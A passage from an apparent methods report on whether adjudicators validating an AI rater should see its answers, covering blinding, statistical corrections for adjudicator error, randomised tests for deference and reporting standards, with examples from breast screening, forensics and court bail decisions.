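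This happened for 1,345 women. The panel recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers the ordinary process had found. Because the first readings were blind, the credit for these 11 cancers is unusually clear. The first readers had missed all of them, and the service had already sent four of the mammograms to arbitration. If the readers had seen the AI's marks from the start, nobody could say how many of the 11 they would have found by themselves.

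The panel could tell what both the AI and people had decided, because its queue contained only cases that the AI had flagged and people had cleared. It recalled 4.1% of these women and found about 8 cancers per 1,000. In Stockholm, where panels could see the AI's output for every case they discussed, they recalled 4.6% and found 10 per 1,000. The software and patients differed, but there is no sign that the delay changed how panels treated the AI's flags.

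The panel decided 63% of the cases within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. It recalled 18% of the women whose cases took more than a minute. It usually dismissed a flag because an earlier mammogram looked the same. De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers were willing and able to overrule the AI. That is plausible, but three years of follow-up are needed to find out how many of the 1,290 women the panel cleared had cancer.

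The disclosure also went in only one direction, and the service never told its readers when they had decided to recall a woman the AI classified as healthy. The number of cancers found could therefore only rise, and the live part of the study could not show whether seeing the AI's answer would have led readers to drop false alarms. This suits a service that wants to find more cancers, but it would give a one-sided measure of an AI's accuracy.

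The readers also knew that the AI was being studied, even though its opinions were hidden. Without its help, they found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues think that taking part may have changed how people read, although a real rise in cancer or longer gaps between screenings during the pandemic could also explain the difference.

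### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, in which examiners who have seen a suspect's clear print start to find its features in a blurred mark. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because of this finding.

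Forensic scientists call the general method linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method limits how far she may change her first analysis afterwards and requires her to document every change. An expanded version covers all the information in a case. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

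For the nutritionist with the strawberry sentence, this would mean reading the sentence and doing her own research first, then seeing the raters' quotations, and finally the AI's reasons and verdict. A limit on changes could require her to name a fact she hadn't known, such as the food database's figure of 58.8 mg, and not just cite the AI's 95% confidence.

An adjudicator can't be influenced by an answer she hasn't yet seen or guessed, so part of the case for hiding or delaying the answer needs no experiment. Experiments have also established the problem that this method addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found effects of confirmation bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had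 confessed or had an alibi.

But showing that information biases people doesn't show that they make better final decisions when they receive it later. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues tests this more directly, but it can't settle the question. The limits on changes and the rule about documenting them rest on principle. Stewart and Kukucka likewise say that recording a decision before revealing the machine's scores would make bias easier to see but would not necessarily prevent it.

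That is reason enough to keep a record of the first decision. In the example of a thousand items, the adjudicator decides 290 disputes blind and rules against the AI in 125, which gives the AI a score of 87.5%. If she then sees the AI's answers and reverses 5% of those 125 decisions, as the veterinary radiologists did, the score rises to 88.1%. If she reverses a third, it rises to 91.7%. An organisation that stores only her final decisions can't tell how much of the score came from her own judgement and how much from the AI's influence.

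If a project stores both the first and final decisions, it can use the first to score the AI and the final ones to correct the dataset. The software should lock each first decision before it reveals anything, since an adjudicator who can go back may alter her record without meaning to. It should also reveal the AI's answers in batches, after she has decided many items, because if she sees one after every item, she may learn to anticipate them, and her later first decisions will no longer be fully independent.

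## When does hiding the AI's answer cost more than it saves?

The AI may judge the disputed items better than the adjudicator, or it may have found something she would miss. If she can't see its answer, she will get some labels wrong that she could have got right. This is the strongest argument against blinding, and it often holds for an organisation that only wants correct labels. It is much weaker for validation, because an organisation can correct for a blind adjudicator's random mistakes but usually can't correct for the AI's influence on her when it doesn't know how large that influence is.

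### An AI that beats the adjudicator

Suppose an AI rater and a human rater disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the AI is right on 900 of them. An adjudicator who decides blind is right 75% of the time, whichever rater is right. She produces 750 correct labels, but would have produced 900 by always following the AI. The second column of the table shows the case where the AI is right on only 600.

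| | AI right in 90% of disputes | AI right in 60% of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels if she always follows the AI | 90% | 60% |
| Correct labels if she decides blind | 75% | 75% |
| AI win rate if she always follows the AI | 100% | 100% |
| AI win rate if she decides blind | 70% | 55% |

Always following the AI gains 150 correct labels in one case and loses 150 in the other. The AI win rate is 100% in both, so it can't show whether following the AI improved the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same extreme case for language models that grade answers. A judge that marks every answer correct will report 100% accuracy, however bad the answers are.

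Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that relying on an AI is appropriate when it was more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. In their example, the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. By this standard, the adjudicator who follows the AI in all 1,000 disputes acts sensibly, even in the 100 where it is wrong. This seems right to me as a rule for decisions, but she can apply it only if someone has already measured how often she and the AI are each right, using decisions the AI did not influence.

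### Correcting a blind adjudicator's mistakes

The blind adjudicator sides with the AI in 675 of the 900 disputes where it is right and, by mistake, in 25 of the 100 where it is wrong. That makes an AI win rate of 70%, well below the 90% it deserves. If the organisation knows how often she errs, it can work backwards. Let t be the share of disputes in which the AI is right, g her accuracy and w the AI win rate. Then

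w = t × g + (1 − t) × (1 − g)

and therefore

t = (w + g − 1) / (2g − 1).

With w = 0.70 and g = 0.75, this gives 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90.

The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and they gave the correction. Here the adjudicator corresponds to the test, and the AI being right corresponds to having the disease. The correction fixes only the AI's score. It doesn't identify which 250 of the adjudicator's 1,000 labels are wrong.

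The simple formula assumes that she is equally accurate whichever rater is right. That may well be false, because if the AI is right about something most people miss, she will probably miss it too. Suppose she is right in 70% of the disputes that the AI should win and 90% of those that the human should win. The AI then wins 64% of disputes, and she is right in 72% overall. Entering 72% for g gives an estimate of 82% instead of 90%. The general version of the formula avoids this error by using her two accuracies separately:

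t = (w + g₀ − 1) / (g₁ + g₀ − 1)

where g₁ is her accuracy when the AI is right and g₀ her accuracy when the human is right.

No version of the correction works if the adjudicator's verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the denominator is zero when a test is as likely to be positive for healthy people as for sick ones. The London screening pairs' decisions on faint cancers were almost unrelated to the truth, so those decisions could not have shown how often the AI was right.

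The organisation also has to know the adjudicator's accuracy, g, and small errors in it can change the estimate substantially. In the worked example, entering 80% for g instead of 75% lowers the estimate to 83%, and entering 70% raises it to 100%. Entering 65% gives 117%, which is impossible, so the organisation would at least know that something is wrong.

The organisation can measure her accuracy by giving her disputes whose true answers it has established independently, but it needs a lot of them. Suppose she decides 290 real disputes and is also tested on 50 known disputes that the AI should win and 50 that it should lose. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% range of about 66% to 100% around the estimate of 90%. About four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the known disputes. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first, then collecting more of whichever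 kind would narrow the range most, which in this example is the disputes that the AI should win.

### If she has already seen the answer

The correction fails when the AI has influenced the adjudicator to an unknown degree. Suppose she adopts the AI's answer unexamined in some disputes and judges the rest with 75% accuracy. An AI win rate of 70% could then mean any of the following:

- The AI is right in 90% of disputes and she never defers.
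- The AI is right in 75% and she defers in a fifth of them.
- The AI is right in 50% and she defers in two-fifths of them.

Applying the simple correction when the adjudicator defers to the AI can make the AI's score less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. If the AI is right in 60% of disputes and the adjudicator defers in 30%, it wins 68.5% of them. The correction raises that to 87%. Her deference added 13.5 points to the AI's win rate, and the correction doubled that error to 27 points by dividing by 2g − 1, which is 0.5 here.

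In principle, the organisation could test the adjudicator on disputes with known answers while she can see the AI's answers. If she defers to the AI in 30% of disputes, she will be right in 82.5% of those where the AI is right and 52.5% of the others, and the organisation can use the general formula to recover the AI's true accuracy from these figures. But this works only if she defers equally often in the test and in her real work. The organisation also couldn't reuse the figures for a second AI whose rationales were more persuasive.

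Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such reuse can fail badly when the judges are language models. He measured each judge's quality by adding its two accuracies and subtracting one, which gives the denominator of the general formula. One judge scored 0.18 on biology answers by the model Gemma 3 and 0.53 on those by Qwen 2.5. On maths answers, it scored 0.64 and 0.67. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. The experiment involved no human adjudicators, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

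### Can a person with the AI's answer beat the AI?

An adjudicator who sees the AI's answer doesn't have to follow it. She might combine it with what she knows and do better than either she or the AI would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

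Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

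Their newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results and shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The second comparison is also demanding because the better party is picked after the fact and may have done better partly by luck. Still, the new review shares almost no studies with the old one, so the agreement between them is fairly convincing.

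These averages reverse the case against blinding, because an adjudicator has more to gain from seeing the AI's output when she is a better judge than the AI, as in the earlier example of a thousand items. When an adjudicator who is right 75% of the time works with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the combination usually does worse than the AI alone. If she can't tell when the AI is wrong, the organisation would get better labels by using the AI's answers without her.

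### Evidence that she can check

A weaker judge can still beat a stronger AI if she can check its answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the AI's answer. They use a maze as an example. Solving it may take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it reaches the exit.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, no explanation clearly produced that benefit. Because Fok and Weld were sorting published results, they could have known the outcomes when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks.

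A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much an adjudicator can lose by not seeing the AI's answer to an item of this kind. The Jacobian conjecture was that a map built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. Mathematicians found a three-dimensional counterexample with the help of the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

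Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", although he thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

A blind adjudicator would probably not have known whether the conjecture was true in three dimensions. If she sees the map, she can settle the question with a short calculation, which a wrong map would fail whoever proposed it. Her verdict then depends on what the AI showed her, but the AI gets credit only if the map is correct. For such items, the organisation can have both correct labels and a fair score.

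Other checks take an expert longer. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a Google model reviewed a cryptography preprint and reported a fatal flaw. The preprint's definition required two digests to match for every choice of random numbers, but its construction made them match only with high probability. An attacker could have used the gap to forge a proof of a false statement. Two outside experts read the model's critique and confirmed the flaw, as did the preprint's authors, who had reason to dispute it. An expert reviewing the proof without seeing the critique might well have missed the flaw, as the authors had. However, this is a single success that Google chose to report, and the model also raised less relevant issues.

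For many items, checking the AI's evidence can establish one answer but not the opposite one. If the AI's path through a maze is broken, another path may still lead out, and if its path reaches an exit, another exit may be nearer. Similarly, confirming the AI's figure in the strawberry sentence doesn't rule out others that it omitted.

One-sided checks may also favour whichever rater alleges an error. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, the adjudicators could read both models' reasons and chose "hallucination" in 83% of the disputes on one dataset and 73% on another. They may have been right, but pointing to an unsupported statement is easier than showing that a text contains none.

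### Disputes that no check settles

Raters sometimes disagree even when they accept the same facts. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* compares a model with human reviewers who judge whether a clinical trial's methods could have distorted its results. Two researchers sorted the disagreements by whether the raters had taken different facts from the trial report or drawn different conclusions from the same facts. An adjudicator can settle the first kind by checking the report. In the second kind, the AI's reasons give her nothing to check but might still persuade her.

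A similar comparison, *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, suggests that in some of these disputes neither rating is clearly right. An expert read both sides' reasons in 85 disputes and agreed with the human in 40 and with GPT-5-mini in 26. In the other 19, the expert placed the right rating between the two.

Other disputes are about definitions. Researchers adjudicating labels for *Core open science practices in major medical journals* corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, which they attributed to disagreement about what counts as sharing. Neither hiding nor showing the AI's answer helps much in such cases. The organisation needs to settle the definition first, and many of the disputes can then be checked.

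The correction formula can't be applied to disputes purely about quality or value, because it depends on g, the adjudicator's rate of agreement with the truth, and nobody can establish the truth in those disputes. The organisation can still usefully report how often blind adjudicators prefer the AI's answer, as long as that figure isn't called accuracy.

### Choosing by purpose

When the goal is to validate the AI, the adjudicator should decide without seeing its answer unless she can check its evidence conclusively. If this makes her less accurate, the AI's score will be less precise, and the remedy is to give her more disputes, including more with known answers.

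For labels, the organisation can limit what it discloses. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts that decision, and that experts spend considerable time on contradictory advice. They recommend giving advice only where the likely benefit justifies that time.

In the example of 1,000 disputes, the blind adjudicator rules against the AI in 300, and the AI is right in 225 of those. Suppose she then sees the AI's evidence for these 300 only. If the evidence is decisive every time, her accuracy rises from 75% to 97.5%, above the AI's 90%. If she can't check the evidence and changes her mind as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, in about 5% of cases, her accuracy rises to 76.5% at most.

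In that second situation, the organisation should simply use the AI's answers, if blind decisions have shown that the AI is the better judge. It should also keep sending a random sample of disputes to blind adjudicators, because the 90% figure may not hold when the model or subject changes.

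## How can one test whether an adjudication was influenced?

An organisation that sends a random sample of disputes to blind adjudicators can test for influence by comparing their verdicts with those from disputes in which adjudicators see the AI's answer. If disputes were assigned purely at random, any difference in verdicts larger than chance would explain comes from what the adjudicators saw.

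That comparison can show that the AI's answer changed the verdicts, but not whether it made them worse. To find that out, the organisation needs some disputes for which it knows the correct answer.

### Hiding the answer at random

The test works like this:

1. Before anyone reads a dispute, a program assigns it at random to a blind arm or a shown arm.
2. In the blind arm, the adjudicator sees neither rater's answer, since one would give away the other. In the shown arm, she sees whatever adjudicators normally see.
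3. Every adjudicator works in both arms, so that differences between people don't look like an effect of the AI.
4. The organisation compares the AI win rates in the two arms.

In the earlier example of a thousand items, the AI wins 56.9% of disputes when the adjudicator decides blind and 69.8% when she adopts its answer unexamined 30% of the time. The usual formula for the number of disputes needed in each arm is

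n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Here that is 7.84 × 0.456 / 0.0167, or about 214 disputes per arm. The thousand items produce only 290 disputes, or 145 per arm, which would reveal the gap about 64% of the time. The organisation would need roughly 1,500 items.

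The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. In a large experiment on people who review AI answers, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) allowed for this by planning for a sample 25% larger. The same increase here gives about 268 disputes per arm.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a test in a Wisconsin court, covering 1,891 cases in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. The judge received a recommendation from a scoring formula, based on the person's age and criminal history, in a random half of the cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where it was hidden and 75.5% where it was shown, a rise of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0).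 The judge's error rate did not measurably change. Recommendations of cash bail seem to have had more effect than recommendations of release. The match rate was 43% hidden and 52% shown for cash bail, and 85% hidden and 89% shown for release.

Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, just as a screening service can't immediately find out which of the women it cleared have cancer. Randomisation partly solves this problem by making the two arms alike, so about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge released fewer such people in one arm, the judge must have required bail from more of them there. Likewise, if a screening service's panels found fewer cancers in one arm, the service could infer that they missed more there, without testing the women they cleared.

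This reasoning holds only if the AI's output affects the outcome through the decision alone. It would fail if the doctor who takes the biopsy also saw the AI's marks and searched more thoroughly because of them.

### Disputes in which the AI is wrong

A higher win rate can have opposite causes. The two adjudicators in this table produce exactly the same win rates.

| | She defers | She learns |
|---|---|---|
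| Share of disputes in which the AI is right | 58.6% | 75% |
| How often she sides with it when it is right | 90% blind, 93% shown | 64% blind, 90% shown |
| How often she sides with it when it is wrong | 10% blind, 37% shown | 36% blind, 10% shown |
| AI win rate | 56.9% blind, 69.8% shown | 56.9% blind, 69.8% shown |

The left column describes the adjudicator from the earlier example. The right column describes someone who knows less but finds facts in the AI's evidence that she would otherwise have missed, and uses them well. An organisation that is still validating its AI doesn't know how often the AI is right, so it can't tell from the win rates which of these adjudicators it employs. It can distinguish them by looking at disputes in which the AI is wrong, where seeing the AI's answer makes the first adjudicator side with the AI almost four times as often and the second much less often.

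So the organisation should collect disputes whose answers it has established without the AI's help, through a biopsy, say, or a blind panel. It then picks out those that the AI got wrong and assigns them at random to the blind and shown arms. For the adjudicator who defers, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.63) / (0.37 − 0.10)²

which comes to about 35 disputes per arm, a sixth of the number that the comparison of win rates needs.

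Deference is hard to detect in disputes where the AI is right. The blind adjudicator already sides with the AI in 90% of them, so deferring raises the figure only to 93%, and detecting that difference would take about 1,350 disputes per arm. These disputes are still worth including because they reveal any benefit of seeing the AI's answer or rationale. For the adjudicator who learns, about 38 disputes per arm would be enough to detect that benefit.

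The kind of error used in a test matters as much as the number of errors. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures but presented each one with the words "according to the AI", and experts had already established the correct values. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions. A test using only swapped digits would therefore make these reviewers seem much less influenced by the AI than a test using only misapplied definitions.

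Neither conclusion would be safe, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures. People may have missed the definition errors because the definitions were hard. On one table with a difficult definition, participants accepted the correct figure only 21% of the time. A test with known errors therefore needs a blind arm, like any other test.

Participants in the experiment rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected. If the adjudication form requires a justification only when the adjudicator overrules the AI, the test will partly measure her reluctance to write one.

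### Swapping the names, or planting an answer

When one rater has said "accurate" and the other "inaccurate", a swap test shows the adjudicator both answers and changes only the names beside them. For each dispute, a program randomly attributes "accurate" to the AI and "inaccurate" to the human, or the reverse. The organisation then compares how often the adjudicator rules "accurate" in the two versions.

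One test is to place the AI's name at random beside one of the two answers in each dispute, then compare how often the adjudicator rules "accurate" in each arm. An adjudicator who ignores the source will do so equally often in both. One who adopts the AI's apparent answer in 30% of disputes and splits evenly on the rest will rule "accurate" 65% of the time when the AI's name is beside that answer and 35% of the time when it isn't. Detecting this gap takes only about 40 disputes per arm and doesn't require knowing the right answers. The test also comes close to the definition of independence, since it measures whether the verdict on an item changes with the AI's apparent answer.

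The swap test is less informative when the raters also give rationales. If the AI's argument stays beside its answer and only the name changes, an adjudicator persuaded by the argument may favor that answer under either name. The test would show no influence, because it can detect only trust in the source. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, naming AI as the source made little difference to how often crowdworkers adopted GPT-4's suggested themes, although the suggestions themselves had a large effect.

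The organisation can measure the influence of the answer itself by planting a false "AI answer" on items with known labels and comparing the resulting verdicts with blind verdicts. It can plant as many errors as it needs, of any kind, but this method has several drawbacks.

The most obvious problem with invented errors is realism. They may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a false label needs a false rationale to go with it. Beck and colleagues modelled their errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. The organisation can instead use real outputs. A model that gives one answer in most runs will sometimes give the other, with its own rationale, and adjudicators can be shown that minority output. This avoids inventing anything, but it works only for items on which the model's answer varies between runs, and those may be the items on which people defer to it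 most.

Published experiments can't replace a test on the organisation's own adjudicators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of these, 20 recruited novices and seven used simulated AI.

Planting answers also means deceiving the adjudicators. A reasonable compromise is to tell them in advance that some answers over the coming months will be tests, without saying which, and to explain the results to them afterwards. The warning may make them more careful, so the test could understate their normal deference to the AI. If the cases involve patients, the organisation should use only old ones whose outcomes no longer depend on the verdict.

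Planted errors might also teach adjudicators to distrust the AI, though Beck and colleagues found little sign of this. Half of their participants started with three wrong figures and half with three right ones, and the two groups showed no meaningful difference in how they handled the next seven. But participants saw only ten tables, and an adjudicator who works with the same AI for a year may react differently.

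The verdicts from the test can contaminate the reference labels. Suppose 40 of the 290 disputes show a planted false answer. The adjudicator who defers will get about 15 wrong instead of four, and those 11 extra errors will enter the dataset unless someone removes them. Someone who never saw the planted answer should assign the final label to each of these items. The software should also store planted answers separately from the AI's real ones, or someone may later score the AI on an answer it never gave.

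### What first and final decisions add

Under sequential disclosure, the adjudicator gives a verdict on each dispute before and after seeing the AI's answer, so the organisation can count how often she switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when her first decision differs from the AI's answer and either her decision or the AI's answer is right.

| | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own |
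|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row in which she switches, and relative self-reliance is the share in the bottom row in which she keeps her answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both alongside the plain switch rate, which counts switches regardless of who was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate of switching to right answers by the rate of switching to wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that she is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong.

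The split matters because adjudicators with the same overall switch rate can differ greatly in how switching affects their accuracy. In the earlier example, the adjudicator's first decision goes against the AI in 125 disputes, of which the AI is right in 17 and wrong in 108. Suppose two adjudicators each switch to the AI's answer in 25 of these disputes, so that both have a switch rate of 20% and the AI's final win rate is 65.5% with either. The first switches in 15 of the 17 disputes where the AI is right and 10 of the 108 where it is wrong, and ends up with five more correct labels than before. The second switches in three of the 17 and 22 of the 108, and ends up with 19 fewer.

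Papers define "over-reliance" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional measure that counts every case in which a person's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, even if she had already chosen it on her own. By that measure, an adjudicator who errs in 10% of disputes would score 10% for over-reliance even if she never saw the AI's answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's, which excludes these coincidences.

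Logs can't show influence where the first decision already matched the AI's answer, although seeing the match may have made the adjudicator more confident in a wrong decision. Writing down a first decision can also make her reluctant to change it, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have been, so her switching rate may understate how often she would follow an answer that she saw from the start. To measure that, the organisation still needs the randomised comparison.

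People also change their minds without seeing an AI's answer. To account for this, the organisation can ask adjudicators to review some disputes a second time without showing them anything new. If they change 5% of those verdicts and 20% of the verdicts where they see the AI's answer, only the extra 15 percentage points are due to the AI.

### The same average from different labels

Average agreement with an AI can stay almost the same while many individual judgments change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) reanalysed five pathologists' labels at 1,144 places in breast-cancer images, comparing them with the output of a program called HoVer-Net. The pathologists had labelled the images under two conditions, and they agreed with HoVer-Net 54.66% of the time in one and 54.73% in the other. But in 19.6% of the 5,188 cases where the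 same pathologist judged the same place under both conditions, agreement with HoVer-Net changed. The pathologist agreed only in the second condition in 515 cases and only in the first in 503, so the changes almost cancelled out.

Olayinka's score for HoVer-Net stayed at 54.7% even though a fifth of the labels changed. This is no evidence that readers resist an AI whose answer they can see, because these readers never saw HoVer-Net's answers. The labels come from *NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2022), which asked pathologists, medical students and graduates to mark and classify cell nuclei. In the "Unbiased" condition, participants saw no suggestions. In the "Evaluation" condition, they saw suggested outlines and cell types from a different program, a version of Mask R-CNN.

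The 19.6% does not measure the influence of Mask R-CNN either. The readers all completed the condition without suggestions first, so they had more practice by the time they saw any. They might also have changed many labels on a second look without suggestions, but the comparison did not include one. Olayinka therefore treats the difference between the conditions as descriptive, not causal.

Amgad and colleagues report more reassuring figures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, labels made with and without suggestions agreed at 0.87 for pathologists and 0.74 for the students and graduates. These figures measure agreement on the type of cell, whereas Olayinka looked at whether readers had marked a nucleus at all, which Amgad and colleagues found to be the larger source of disagreement. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict.

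The reanalysis is a reason not to treat equal win rates in adjudication as proof that the AI had no influence. An AI could move some adjudicators towards its answers and others away from them, or have opposite effects on different kinds of item. If these effects cancelled out, the organisation would find no gap between the blind and shown arms, even though many individual labels depended on what the adjudicator saw. Comparing the arms separately for each adjudicator and each kind of item would expose some of this influence, but would require a larger sample.

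### What studies have to disclose

Readers of a validation usually can't run any of these tests, so they depend on what its authors disclose. In medicine, the main reporting standard for studies of AI accuracy is STARD-AI, set out in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Under item 17b of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should state whether clinical information and "index test results were available to the assessors of the reference ...". The index test is the test being evaluated, here the AI rater, and the assessors are those who decide the right answer, here the adjudicators.

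The requirement originated outside AI. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a guideline for root-canal dentistry, has an item with almost the same wording. It explains that if the reference standard calls for subjective interpretation, knowing the test's result may guide the assessor and lead to an overestimate of the test's accuracy. If assessors lean against the AI, as the Stockholm panels seemed to, the result is an underestimate instead.

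These items require a study to disclose whether its adjudicators were blinded, so a study whose adjudicators saw everything can comply by saying so. QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in published studies, goes further by having reviewers judge whether assessors interpreted the reference standard "without knowledge of the results of the index test". Authors often seem to leave this unclear. Of ten assessments tabulated in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, a paper on using language models for such reviews, seven were "unclear" and three were "yes".

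A good disclosure can be short. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a middle-ear disorder, reports withholding the results of the tests under study from its expert panel to avoid inflating the tests' accuracy. The one exception was tympanometry, which the panel saw because clinics already use it routinely. Readers can therefore tell that tympanometry's accuracy figure is the one to distrust.

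For AI raters, a yes or no to item 17b doesn't show whether adjudicators saw a label, a confidence score or a full rationale, or whether they had already recorded a decision. Olayinka recommends that authors also report how many labels changed in each direction, whether an AI influenced the labelling, and whether it was the same AI that the study evaluates. Without that last detail, a reader could easily think the 54.7% figure came from a test of deference.
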